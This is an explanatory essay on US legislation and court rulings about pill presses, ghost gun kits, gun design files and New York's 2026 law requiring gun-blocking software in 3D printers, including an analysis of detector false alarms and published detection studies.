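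The PRESS Act is mainly a criminal law aimed at foreign suppliers. Its House version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7184* (2026), and its Senate version is the U.S. Senate's *S. 4446* (2026). It would allow up to eight years in prison for illicitly making or distributing machines, parts or gelatin capsules, according to *Senator Moody Sponsors PRESS Act to Stop Drug Cartels*, from the senator's office.

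| | Fight Illicit Pill Presses Act | STOPP Act | PRESS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Senate, September 2025 | House, February 2025 | House, January 2026; Senate, April 2026 |
| Parts covered | Punches and dies | Nine kinds of part, plus any the Attorney General adds | Punches, dies, gelatin capsules and related equipment |
| Serial numbers | Yes | Yes | Not its purpose |
| Registration | No | Yearly for makers, importers and dealers | Not its purpose |
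| Risk for someone who only owns a machine | Knowingly keeping one whose required number someone has removed | The same, or knowingly keeping one that lacks a required number | Little without intent to make illegal drugs |

The PRESS Act would probably affect hobbyists least. Its sponsors say it would criminalize importing equipment in order to make illicit drugs, so prosecutors would have to prove a criminal purpose. Federal law already punishes people who possess a press intending to make illegal drugs with it, and the bill would apply a similar rule to overseas suppliers.

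Under Cornyn's bill, the owner of an old machine could keep it without a serial number but might need one to sell it, because the marking rule would apply only to machines made, sold, delivered, imported or exported after the new regulations take effect. The bill keeps the existing definition of a machine, so the Attorney General could require an engraved serial number on a second-hand capsule tray. The Attorney General could also exempt such trays, since the bill requires numbers only "when and as required by regulations".

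The STOPP Act would affect amateurs much more. It counts assembly as manufacturing, so a student who puts together a press from parts would have to register every year. So would a hobbyist who imports one machine. The Attorney General would consider applicants' past experience in the trade when deciding whether to register them, and beginners have none. The bill would affect private sellers less, because it defines dealers as people who regularly buy and resell for profit. The Attorney General could waive registration for some manufacturers and importers.

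Two years after the STOPP Act became law, it would become a crime to keep a machine knowing that it lacks a required serial number. People who already owned one would have a defence if they could prove that, within 180 days, they sold it to a registered business, had such a business engrave a number on it, or destroyed it. Destroying it would be the obvious choice for the owner of a cheap hand press.

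The case for serial numbers is that police could trace a press they find to its buyer. *Cornyn, Coons, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Combat Fentanyl-Laced Pill Production* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office, says that authorities have seized illicit presses in 43 states, probably a small share of those in use. All seven endorsers it lists are police, narcotics or anti-drug organisations. Serial numbers would help with machines that are first sold lawfully, as the ones on eBay were. They would help less with smuggled parts, which the PRESS Act's sponsors say often arrive labelled as "furniture parts", because a smuggler who lies on a customs form won't engrave a traceable number. The STOPP Act addresses this by making it an offence to possess an unnumbered machine, but a hobbyist's old press would also be unnumbered.

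None of the three had become law by late 2026. In November the DEA still described serial numbers on its website as a proposal from the administration and members of Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

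## Gun kits, milling machines and gun files

American gun law, like the law on pill presses, puts most of its duties on sellers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in guns to have a federal licence. Licence holders must keep sales records and run a background check on private buyers before handing over a gun. Manufacturers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number, which police can use to trace the first buyer of a gun found at a crime scene.

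People who make a gun for themselves aren't in the gun business. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, accepts that they may do so with a 3D printer or other tools, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Security equipment must be able to detect the gun, but it generally doesn't need a serial number. Only people who may lawfully own a gun have this freedom, and states can restrict it. The freedom mattered little in 1968, when milling equipment and designs cost too much for most people to make a reliable gun at home.

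### The part that counts as a gun

A 1938 act of Congress regulated every part of a gun. The 1968 act covers far fewer, most importantly the frame or receiver, the body that houses the firing mechanism. This part counts as a firearm even when a dealer sells it alone, so the buyer has to pass a background check. Federal law requires no check for a separate trigger, barrel or magazine.

Some companies relied on that distinction to sell kits with everything needed for a working pistol. They left the frame slightly unfinished and argued that it was therefore not yet a frame. On that view the kit was a box of unregulated parts, so the seller needed no licence and the buyer needed no background check. The assembled pistol was a ghost gun, a privately made firearm without a serial number. Hobbyists enjoyed building the kits, but people who would fail a background check also had a reason to buy them.

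In 2022 ATF issued a rule to close this gap. It extended the definition of a firearm to kits that "may readily be completed, assembled, restored, or otherwise converted" to fire, and similarly extended the definition of a frame or receiver. ATF judges "readily" by eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish the product. The rule does not cover raw castings and blocks of metal until they are clearly identifiable as unfinished gun parts.

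The rule required sellers of easily finished kits to get a licence, add serial numbers and check their customers, as other gun sellers do, but it did not ban building guns at home. The word "readily" gives the rule a capability definition with a limit on effort. Without that limit, the definition would cover the metal stock in a school workshop, because a skilled machinist with enough time can turn a plain block into a receiver.

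### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Kit makers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. A Texas district court and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the 1968 act never applies to a kit or an unfinished frame, however easy it is to complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

The challengers had attacked these parts of the rule as a whole, so the government only had to show that the act clearly covered some products. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used as his example a pistol kit that Polymer80 sold as "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

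Gorsuch first considered whether the kit was a "weapon", since the act covers only weapons that can fire, are designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to do so. He reasoned that people often name an unfinished object after what it will become, if its purpose is obvious. A writer calls her manuscript a novel, and someone who buys a flat-packed table from IKEA says he has bought a table. The act also lists starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons, and the majority used them to interpret "readily". A person without special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour, so the majority reasoned that a kit requiring no more time, skill or equipment must also qualify.

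Gorsuch reasoned similarly about unfinished frames. The act requires serial numbers on the frames of some incomplete weapons, so "frame" can't mean only a finished frame. ATF had also regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The challengers said they did not object to that older practice, and he thought this concession all but defeated their argument.

The challengers' best argument was that Congress mentions parts explicitly when it wants to regulate them. The act's definition of a destructive device includes a "combination of parts" that can be readily assembled into one, but its definition of an ordinary gun has no such words. Gorsuch answered that the gun definition could be narrower and still include some kits. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought Congress had left kits out. He argued that a kit, like a block of metal, is not something to fight with, and that any doubt about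 a criminal statute should be resolved in favour of defendants. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* also says that Congress had repeatedly refused to add kits to the act. Thomas's reading is clearer, but it would let a seller avoid the act by selling a gun that needs a few more minutes' work.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was narrower. He agreed that the act covers the two Polymer80 products Gorsuch discussed, but he doubted that a couple of valid examples should be enough to uphold an entire rule, and he wanted the parties to argue that question first.

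The Court didn't decide which less complete kits the act covers. Gorsuch compared the problem to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. The Court also didn't decide how much weight ATF may give to tools, templates and instructions when it classifies a frame, and it didn't consider any constitutional objections.

That uncertainty is hardest on small sellers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, warned that someone acting in good faith could have trouble telling which products the law covers, even though violations can lead to prison. Prosecutors who charge someone over a missing licence, record or serial number must prove that the person knew they were breaking the law. For a missing background check, they need only prove that the person knew the facts. The government told the Court it would probably not charge anyone who was honestly unaware of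 the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that makers in doubt can send ATF a product and ask for a classification. That is reasonable advice for a manufacturer, but a one-person workshop might drop the product instead.

### The rule since the ruling

The administration that won the case had inherited the rule from its predecessor and didn't much like it. President Trump had ordered a review of federal gun regulations, but government lawyers kept defending this one. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells kits and publishes gun files, stayed in the lawsuit to pursue its constitutional claims. Its July 2025 brief responds to ATF's arguments that the rule was clear enough (Defense Distributed, 2025).

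ATF also asked the Texas court to pause the case for 90 days because a rule change was coming, according to USCCA's *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule*. In May 2026, however, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* still described the rule as under legal review and said ATF would propose changes only if the review found they were needed.

A less prominent part of the rule made dealers keep their sales records indefinitely. ATF has proposed limiting this to 20 or 30 years, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. Parsons (2026), writing for the gun control group Everytown, estimates in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* that the change could hinder about 50,000 gun traces a year.

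On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, declared the rule's two central definitions unconstitutional. He found that they violate the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, and that they are too vague because the eight factors never establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as precedents. O'Connor replied that those laws dealt with accidents and defective products, while ATF's purpose was to trace guns and keep them from people barred from having them.

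His order protects only Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group that sued alongside the company, and it covers only four of the company's products. Everyone else must still follow the rule, as The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions* (2026) notes, and the government was entitled to appeal. As written, the order seems to let a hobbyist gain some protection by joining the foundation. Amateur radio operators must pass a test to gain their privileges, but membership of a gun rights group is not evidence of skill or a clean criminal record.

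### California's rule on machines

California went further with three laws. AB 1621 (2022) brought unfinished frames under the state's gun laws, AB 1089 (2023) extended state controls to 3D printers and design files, and AB 1263 (2025) targeted people who help others make guns illegally. *AB 2047* (2026), the Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a later bill, describes the combined result.

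California calls an unfinished frame a "firearm precursor part". The definition covers anything that someone could readily turn into a working frame or receiver, and anything a company markets for that purpose. A part made slightly harder to finish is therefore still covered if the seller advertises it as the start of a gun.

The state allows only manufacturers it has licensed to make guns with a 3D printer or a CNC milling machine, which cuts metal or plastic by following a digital file. With some exceptions, it also bans selling, buying or possessing a printer or CNC mill whose "sole or primary function" is making guns.

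A high school can own a general CNC mill without a licence, a registration or special software. Students use the mill to cut brackets, gears and robot parts, and although it could also cut a receiver, that isn't its primary function. A student who made a receiver on it would still break the law, because the ban on use applies to any computer-controlled mill. California also forbids minors to make guns by any method. The rules therefore restrict machines that few schools would want and uses that no school would allow.

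This purpose definition does little to stop a person who buys an ordinary mill and ignores the law. It also leaves room for argument over machines sold mainly to gun-makers. The committee describes a $3,250 desktop mill that comes programmed to complete several assault-style weapons. The mill's owner could point out that it also cuts other parts, and a court would have to decide what it is mainly for. New York's printer law avoids that argument by covering machines according to what they can do, but it would require a built-in safeguard on printers that nobody has used to make a gun.

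Adult hobbyists in California can still build guns with hand tools or a manually operated machine. State law lets an unlicensed person make up to three guns a year if they meet its other requirements. The 2025 law also requires sellers of gun-making machines, accessories and separate barrels to give customers certain notices and verify their age.

### Design files and free speech

A digital file can describe the shape of a gun part, and anyone who has the file can send it around the world in seconds. Defense Distributed has been in court for years over whether it may publish such files. In 2018 it reached a settlement with the Justice Department that allowed publication, but a federal judge ruled the deal illegal in 2019.

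New Jersey's attorney general had meanwhile ordered the company to stop publishing files for the state's residents. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun component. A 2022 amendment made the offence more serious, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The company now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

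Defense Distributed argued that computer code is speech, so the First Amendment limits what New Jersey can do. It relied on two cases that professors had brought in the 1990s against export rules on encryption software. One professor wanted to publish the code for an encryption method, and the other wanted to post code online to show how computers work. Appeals courts sided with both, though one of the opinions was later withdrawn. The court in the second case compared code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate.

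In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the company's argument. The company's lawyer attached the opinion to a later filing, Flores's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but did not accept that it covers all code, because code, unlike a musical score, also makes machines do things. They pointed out that robbing a bank would teach people how to rob one, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

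Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider what kind of code is involved, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, and what ideas, if any, it conveys. The company lost because its complaint didn't give enough of these facts. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add them. The ruling therefore did not settle whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) predicts that the results of other disputes over code will depend on how expressive judges find the code.

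The company had also argued that "may be used" was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use might be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that a jury can decide as a question of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. Six months later Judge O'Connor found "readily" too vague in the federal kit rule. The rulings are compatible, because New Jersey's law depends on whether a file can do a particular job, while the federal rule depends on how close an object is to completion. A hobbyist would probably find the New Jersey test easier to apply, but that law has no exception for files that are hard to use.

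Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

### A student or researcher with a file

New Jersey's law on distributing gun files doesn't restrict most writing about printed guns. The Third Circuit said it does not cover text files about federal gun laws, a history of the first printed pistol, or a comparison of different ammunition magazines, so a student can write an essay on any of these. If the student sends classmates in New Jersey a working digital model of a gun part, attaching an essay doesn't remove the legal risk. The student could argue that the file was expressive, but only as a defendant or by bringing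 a lawsuit first.

Another New Jersey law, passed in 2026, prohibits unlicensed people from possessing digital instructions for printing guns, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. This shifts control from distributing files to possessing them. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun rights site, says that some gun owners download such files to express their beliefs and never intend to print them. A student might download one out of curiosity, or to learn how a filter recognises gun parts. Whether this was a crime would depend heavily on whether prosecutors must prove an intent to print. Washington State's 2026 law also targets design files.

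California relies partly on lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute "digital firearm manufacturing code" to anyone in the state other than federally licensed gun manufacturers, military personnel on duty, law enforcement agencies and forensic laboratories. These exceptions don't include universities, so a computer scientist who shares gun files with a colleague at a California university may take a legal risk that a police laboratory would not, even if both are trying to detect printed guns.

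Such research can help the police. An Australian-led team reported in 2026 that some printing materials have distinct chemical signatures, which might help investigators link a seized gun to its source. Other researchers have studied whether the marks a printer leaves could identify the machine. This work doesn't always require sharing design files, but research on detecting the files would. The known disputes involve a company and an advocacy group, not students or academics, so harm to research is a reasonable concern but has not yet been documented.

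### Did the kit rules reduce ghost guns?

American police submitted about 1,600 suspected ghost guns to ATF for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The total from 2017 through 2023 was about 92,700. California's count reached nearly 11,000 in 2021, then fell 23% by 2023.

These figures count only guns that police found and reported. They leave out hobbyists' guns that never attract police attention, so they can't show what share of home-built guns end up in crime. Part of the national increase may also reflect more police forces learning to recognise ghost guns and submit them for tracing. States Newsroom reports that the 92,700 traces were linked to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent offences, together about 6% of the total. Some of the rest may have come from arrests for illegal possession.

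California's fall came at about the right time for the kit rules to have caused it. AB 1621 and the federal rule both came in 2022, after the state's peak. But the federal rule applied across the country, and the national count rose by more than 40% from 2021 to 2023. If the two counts were directly comparable, the number outside California would have more than doubled. The federal rule alone therefore probably doesn't explain California's fall. The state's own laws, alone or together with the federal rule, are a more likely explanation.

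Another possible explanation is that shootings declined across the United States after surging during the pandemic, since fewer shootings would usually mean fewer recovered guns of every kind. To separate that trend from the effect of the kit rules, researchers would need to know whether ghost guns fell as a share of all the guns police recovered in California. Someone could also buy a kit in 2020, build it in 2021 and have the gun seized in 2023, so a successful rule might take years to show up fully in the figures. The federal rule was also under challenge in court for much of this period, which may have encouraged some sellers to keep selling kits.

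People may also have switched from kits to printers. The sponsor of California's later printer bill cites an Everytown report that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Everytown supports the bill, and a percentage without underlying numbers can make a small problem look large. Even so, a rule on kits would do little to stop someone who prints the frame at home. The kit rules probably helped reduce ghost guns in California, but two annual counts from one state aren't enough to show by how much.

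### What home builders object to

Home gun-makers' main objection is that the federal rule restricts an old and lawful pastime. NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver”* (2026) describes private gun-making as a longstanding tradition of law-abiding citizens. O'Connor agreed that it was common in early America. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES MOTION IN CASE CHALLENGING ATF’S FRAME AND RECEIVER RULE* (2026) adds that the rule treats objects as firearms before they can fire.

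The federal rule still lets hobbyists buy and build gun kits, provided the seller runs a background check and the frame has a serial number. But buyers lose their anonymity, because the seller must keep a record of the sale. Some builders care a great deal about this because they fear that sales records could one day become a national register of gun owners, which federal law forbids.

This reply is weaker in states that restrict making guns. A Californian who enjoys designing gun parts for a 3D printer can't solve the problem with a background check, because the state allows only licensed manufacturers to use that method. Colorado passed a similar ban on printing guns in May 2026. By Everytown's count, at least eight states and the District of Columbia now specifically outlaw 3D-printed guns.

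William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation told States Newsroom that governments should punish violent criminals instead, because "the gun is not the problem". Everytown's Monisha Henley answered that the aim is to keep guns from people who shouldn't have them before anyone gets hurt. Punishment after a shooting can't do that, while a background check at least puts an obstacle in a buyer's way. Sack's argument is stronger against the laws on files and printers, since making it a further offence to download a file is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

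Nobody knows how many hobbyists have given up building guns. Federal law never required home builders to register, so there is no count from before 2022 to compare with a later one. Kit sales are a poor substitute because a fall would include the sales the rule was meant to stop, those to criminals who could no longer buy without a background check.

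## Background checks and gun-blocking software for 3D printers in New York

New York lawmakers first tried to regulate 3D printers with a bill requiring background checks on buyers, similar to the federal checks on people who buy guns from dealers. The bill stalled in committee. In May 2026 the state passed a law that requires gun-blocking software in the printers instead of checks on buyers. That requirement won't take effect until about 2029, if it takes effect at all.

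### Fingerprints for a printer

In January 2025 Jenifer Rajkumar, a member of the State Assembly, introduced bill A2228, a new version of A8132 from 2023. *Assembly Bill A2228* (New York State Senate, 2025) would have required retailers to request a buyer's criminal record from the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services before selling a printer that could make a gun or any component of one. The division could have sent the buyer's fingerprints to the FBI and would have had 15 business days to respond to the retailer. The retailer could not have sold such a printer to anyone whose record disqualified them from holding a gun licence.

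This was in effect a licence, because the buyer needed the state's approval for each purchase. It covered nearly every printer on the market, because the definition depended on what a printer could make. Popular Science's *New York considers background check for 3D printers* pointed out that even the common models in public libraries and schools can make most gun parts.

Someone buying a 3D printer for home use would have had to give fingerprints and wait up to three weeks for a machine that can cost a few hundred dollars. The amateur radio exam tests whether applicants understand radio, but this check would have tested only whether buyers could lawfully own a gun. A person with an old felony conviction could have been refused a printer even if they wanted it to make robot parts. On the bill's web page, a father with a drug offence from 15 years earlier complained that he would be unable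 to buy a printer for his robotics-loving son.

For schools and libraries, the main burden would have been delay. The bill described a check on the "purchaser", which suits an individual buyer better than a school district. An employee would presumably have had to give fingerprints on the district's behalf. Pupils and library visitors could then have used the printer without a check, because the bill covered only purchases. Commenters feared the bill would hinder library workshops and research institutions. A2228 remained in the Assembly's Codes Committee and never became law, so nobody could test that fear.

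### The law that passed

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul instead used the state budget bill to propose a ban on selling 3D printers without gun-blocking software. The Assembly's version would only have set up a feasibility study and a library of gun files. The final law included the ban, the study and the library. Hochul signed it on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026).

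Section 837-aa of the Executive Law covers the definitions, the study and the library. Its definition of a 3D printer includes computer-controlled mills, so a new mill for a school workshop would also need the safeguard. It is unclear how a mill would comply, because its instructions describe only cuts. A printer builds the whole object, but the shape a mill produces also depends on the block of metal or plastic that the operator clamps into it.

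The safeguard, which the law calls "blocking technology", must refuse every job until a detection algorithm has cleared the file. If the checking software fails, or needs an internet connection that a classroom doesn't have, a compliant printer can't print anything, even a chess piece. The algorithm must look for complete guns, unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that convert a pistol into a machine gun, and any "major component" of a firearm. New York's penal law counts a barrel, which is a kind of tube, as a major component.

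Once Section 396-eeee of the General Business Law takes effect, no person or company may "sell or deliver" a 3D printer in New York unless it has blocking technology. The ban covers a parent who sells an old printer online as well as a manufacturer. It probably also covers a makerspace (a shared workshop for hobbyists) that gives a spare printer to a school. It doesn't cover owning or using a printer, so schools and hobbyists can keep the ones they have. A hobbyist who has installed different software on a printer could keep using it, but couldn't sell it unless it still had the blocking technology.

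The ban has no exemption for schools, universities, libraries, makerspaces or second-hand sellers. Only buyers who hold both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence are exempt, and even they must first write to the attorney general for authorisation. A robotics teacher with a good reason to want an unblocked machine cannot apply for one.

Many hobbyists build printers from kits, and the law doesn't specify whether a box of parts is a "machine". The Supreme Court considered nearly the same question about gun kits. New York's regulators could specify in their rules whether printer kits count, but until they do, small kit sellers can't be sure whether the ban will apply to them.

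### Penalties and the first draft

The law's $5,000 penalty applies only to a "gun industry member", for each "qualified product" it sells unlawfully. The enacted bill (New York State Legislature, 2026) defines those products as guns, ammunition, their component parts and digital gun-making code. The definition doesn't mention printers, so even a gun dealer who sold an unblocked printer could argue that the penalty doesn't apply.

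Ordinary sellers also risk action by the attorney general, who can ask a court to stop their sales and make them repay money. Anyone "damaged" by a violation can sue too, which presumably includes a person shot with a gun made on an unlawfully sold printer. Such a lawsuit could ruin a private seller, though the victim would have to show that the missing safeguard led to the injury.

The January draft (New York State Legislature, 2026) was harsher on hobbyists. It would have fined any seller who broke the rule and required buyer and seller to meet in person. The in-person requirement would have ended ordinary mail order, which matters to students who live hours from a specialist shop.

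| | Governor's draft, January 2026 | Assembly's version | Law signed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group and file library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on selling unblocked printers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meeting in person | Required, except for some government purchases | Not required | Not required |
| Fine for an ordinary seller | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | None | None, but court orders and lawsuits |
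| Who may buy an unblocked printer | Nobody | Anyone | Holders of both gun licences |

Adafruit, which sells electronics to hobbyists, had asked for more, including an exemption for open-source printer software, limits on the liability of schools and libraries, and no compulsory scanning of files, according to Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*. The final law contains none of these. Techdirt overstated the draft's scope by describing it as a rule for every printer operating in the state, since it covered only sales and deliveries.

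### Gun files and research

Software that recognises gun parts needs examples to learn from. The law lets the Division of Criminal Justice Services build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and ask a university or research institution in New York to help run it. Printer manufacturers, software vendors with "demonstrated expertise", and experts in computational design or public safety can have access if they don't publish or misuse the files. A student who helps maintain free printer software as a hobby doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, though the division might be persuaded to count them as an expert.

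The same budget law made it a misdemeanour to knowingly give digital gun-making code to someone who lacks the two gun licences. Senders have a defence if they reasonably believe the recipient won't use the code to make a gun illegally or pass it on unlawfully. The January draft would have made this a felony and had no such defence. The change helps researchers, because a computer scientist who shares files with a colleague to test a detector can point to that purpose.

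### The timetable and the clause that can stop it

The Division of Criminal Justice Services, the Department of State and the State University of New York must convene a working group within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards. The division then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins one year after that. If officials used all the time allowed at each step, the group would have convened by 25 August 2026 and would report by August 2027. The rules would follow by May 2028, and the ban would begin in May 2029.

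By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the group had met, though it may have met privately. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but the later deadlines are counted from the group's first meeting, so a late start would also delay the ban. The group must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and product safety. The division can add other kinds of expert, but the group doesn't have to include a schoolteacher, a librarian or a hobbyist.

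The working group can also stop the process by reporting that requiring blocking technology is "not technologically feasible". The division then doesn't have to write any rules, and the ban can't start without them, so printer sales would continue as before. The law would remain in place, and the group could later decide that the technology had become good enough. Governor Hochul's January draft already included this clause, so her office had allowed for failure from the start.

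Much depends on how the group interprets "feasible." A company could almost certainly build a printer that checks files against a list of known guns. It is much less certain that it could do so cheaply and without blocking many harmless print jobs, and the law sets no limit on the price or the rate of mistakes. The group must recommend minimum performance standards, so it could propose such limits.

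### How a design becomes an object

*C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual 3D printing process. Someone draws an object in design software and saves it as an STL file, which records the shape of its surface. A second program slices the shape into thin layers and turns each one into a list of movements called G-code. The printer follows the list, and its nozzle lays down melted plastic until the layers form the object.

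Software could check the design at any of these stages, and New York's definition covers both design files and machine code. An Associated Press report, *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), explains that the software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject any that are similar. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likened this to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs.

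The comparison is helpful but makes identifying gun parts look a little easier than it is. A leaf usually reveals a tree's species, but a part's shape often doesn't reveal its purpose. The file has no label giving that purpose, and the same spring might go into a door or a catapult. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that a gun's safety switch looks much like a switch for a door, and that even expensive engineering software can't determine what a part will do.

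Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, an example that supporters of blocking often mention. The copier only has to find a special pattern of rings that designers print on the notes. Illegal guns are much harder to detect because their designers have no reason to add a similar mark. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, suggests that printers could instead recognise the shapes of known guns, but notes that one study found more than 2,100 different designs.

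Where the checking happens also affects amateurs. Weinberg says desktop printers lack the processing power for this kind of analysis and often have no internet connection. Manufacturers would therefore have to add better chips or send files to an outside service, which raises objections about privacy and about printers that run on open-source software.

### Why a good detector still stops lawful jobs

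Gun parts are probably a tiny share of what people print, so false alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests. As an invented example, if New Yorkers printed a million objects and 10 were gun parts, a detector that caught 99% of gun parts and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would flag about 10,000 harmless objects and about 10 gun parts.

It would stop about 10 gun parts. It would also stop 1% of the other 999,990 jobs, or about 10,000 lawful objects. Someone whose printer had just refused a job would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of having tried to print a gun part. Lowering the rate of false alarms improves the result:

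| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | Lawful jobs stopped | Gun parts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | About 10 |

The numbers are made up, and nobody has published the true share of gun parts among print jobs. If that share were 1,000 in a million, the first detector would stop about 990 gun parts and just under 10,000 lawful jobs, which many people might consider an acceptable tradeoff.

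Some users would also see more false alarms than the average. A family that prints toy animals might never see one, while a student who prints tubes and brackets for a robotics club could see them often. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that harmless pipes or a wall hook might resemble gun parts. A false alarm could be a minor annoyance if a teacher could review and release the print job. The law doesn't provide for that, although the division's rules might.

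### What tests have found

Published tests have produced encouraging results under easy conditions. *C3PO* describes 62,200 images made from 22 models, including pistols, toy guns, cups and a horse, and software trained to sort them into ten groups. Given the complete printing instructions, the software chose the right group up to 93.6% of the time. On simulated prints in progress, its best score was 78.4%, and on average it chose a group only after about 71 snapshots, from sequences averaging about 100, by which time the printer would have made most of the object.

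*Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping team, reported 98.16% accuracy in a separate test using images from 30 models. In both studies, the software was trained on some views of each object and tested on other views of the same objects. That is much easier than recognising a gun, or ignoring a plumbing part, that it has never seen. The results are also a poor guide to what a detector could do today, because they are eight years old and image recognition has improved enormously since.

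The best recent evidence for supporters of gun-blocking software is Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. The researchers concluded that "the technology is there." Their strongest method missed only 2 of about 4,000 gun devices, some of which had been altered to avoid detection, and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models. The methods that analyse shape took roughly a tenth of a second per file, so speed need not be an obstacle, at least on the computers used in the test.

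The researchers may well be right about the device they studied, but they built their test from 28 designs of that one type, while New York's law also covers barrels, slides, frames and receivers. A thousand harmless models are also too few to rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 3 in every 1,000 lawful jobs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thousand models, and in the invented example it would stop about 3,000 lawful jobs. To show that false alarms are as rare as one in 100,000, researchers would need to test hundreds of thousands of ordinary designs, preferably including many from schools and workshops.

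Companies that sell detection software are confident in it but have offered less evidence. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that makes software for searching shapes, told the Associated Press that the method is "mature" and ready for this problem. *Daring AM*, a column on the trade site 3DPrint.com, describes products from two other companies, Print&Go and 3DPrinterOS, the second of which worked with Montclair State University. Neither company's announcement included accuracy figures. All3DP, another trade publication, looked into the Print&Go product, which several bills cite as a solution, and found only a press release from 2024.

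Some schools may monitor 3D printing even if no law requires it. 3DPrinterOS already markets its software to schools and universities as a way to monitor print jobs and prevent ghost guns. A school that chooses such software can drop it if it blocks too much coursework, but a statewide mandate would remove that option for new printers.

### The case for blocking, and its cost

Supporters argue that other controls are inadequate because removing every copy of a gun file once it is online is nearly impossible, and a ban on printing guns depends on people obeying it. Everytown (2025) therefore considers controls on the printing process itself the most effective step. It also wants schools and libraries to adopt their own policies and software limits. Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, said the law could be "a complete game changer" (ABC7 New York, *New law for New York aims to stop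 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026).

The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts the goal but says in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) that the method "just won't work", because it tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Weinberg thinks a filter would fail against even a modestly motivated person. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports New York's law but also expects it to fail, calling it "more of a political statement than anything else."

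These critics are probably right about skilled and determined gun-makers. Their argument is weaker for teenagers who download a well-known design on impulse, and a filter that stopped some of them could save lives. Nobody has shown how many illegal gun-makers are that easily deterred. Police figures on recovered ghost guns don't help, because they don't measure how much trouble the makers were willing to take.

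Hobbyists would pay for the filter in any case. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) predicts that small printer makers couldn't afford to develop their own detectors, that some brands would leave the state, and that an outside checking service might charge for each job. It even predicts the end of hobby printers in New York. That seems exaggerated, since a shared detector could serve many small makers and existing printers would remain legal. These are all forecasts. No manufacturer is known to have withdrawn a printer from New York because of the law, and the ban is years away.

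Prosecutors want manufacturers to act sooner. Bragg had already urged the printer maker Flashforge to install detection software, according to Everytown. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports that a national group of prosecutors sent a similar request in July 2026 to Flashforge and two other large manufacturers, Bambu Lab and Creality. When the DEA pressed online marketplaces about pill presses, they went further than the law required. If the printer manufacturers did the same, schools and hobbyists could be using blocking software before New York has decided how accurate it must be.

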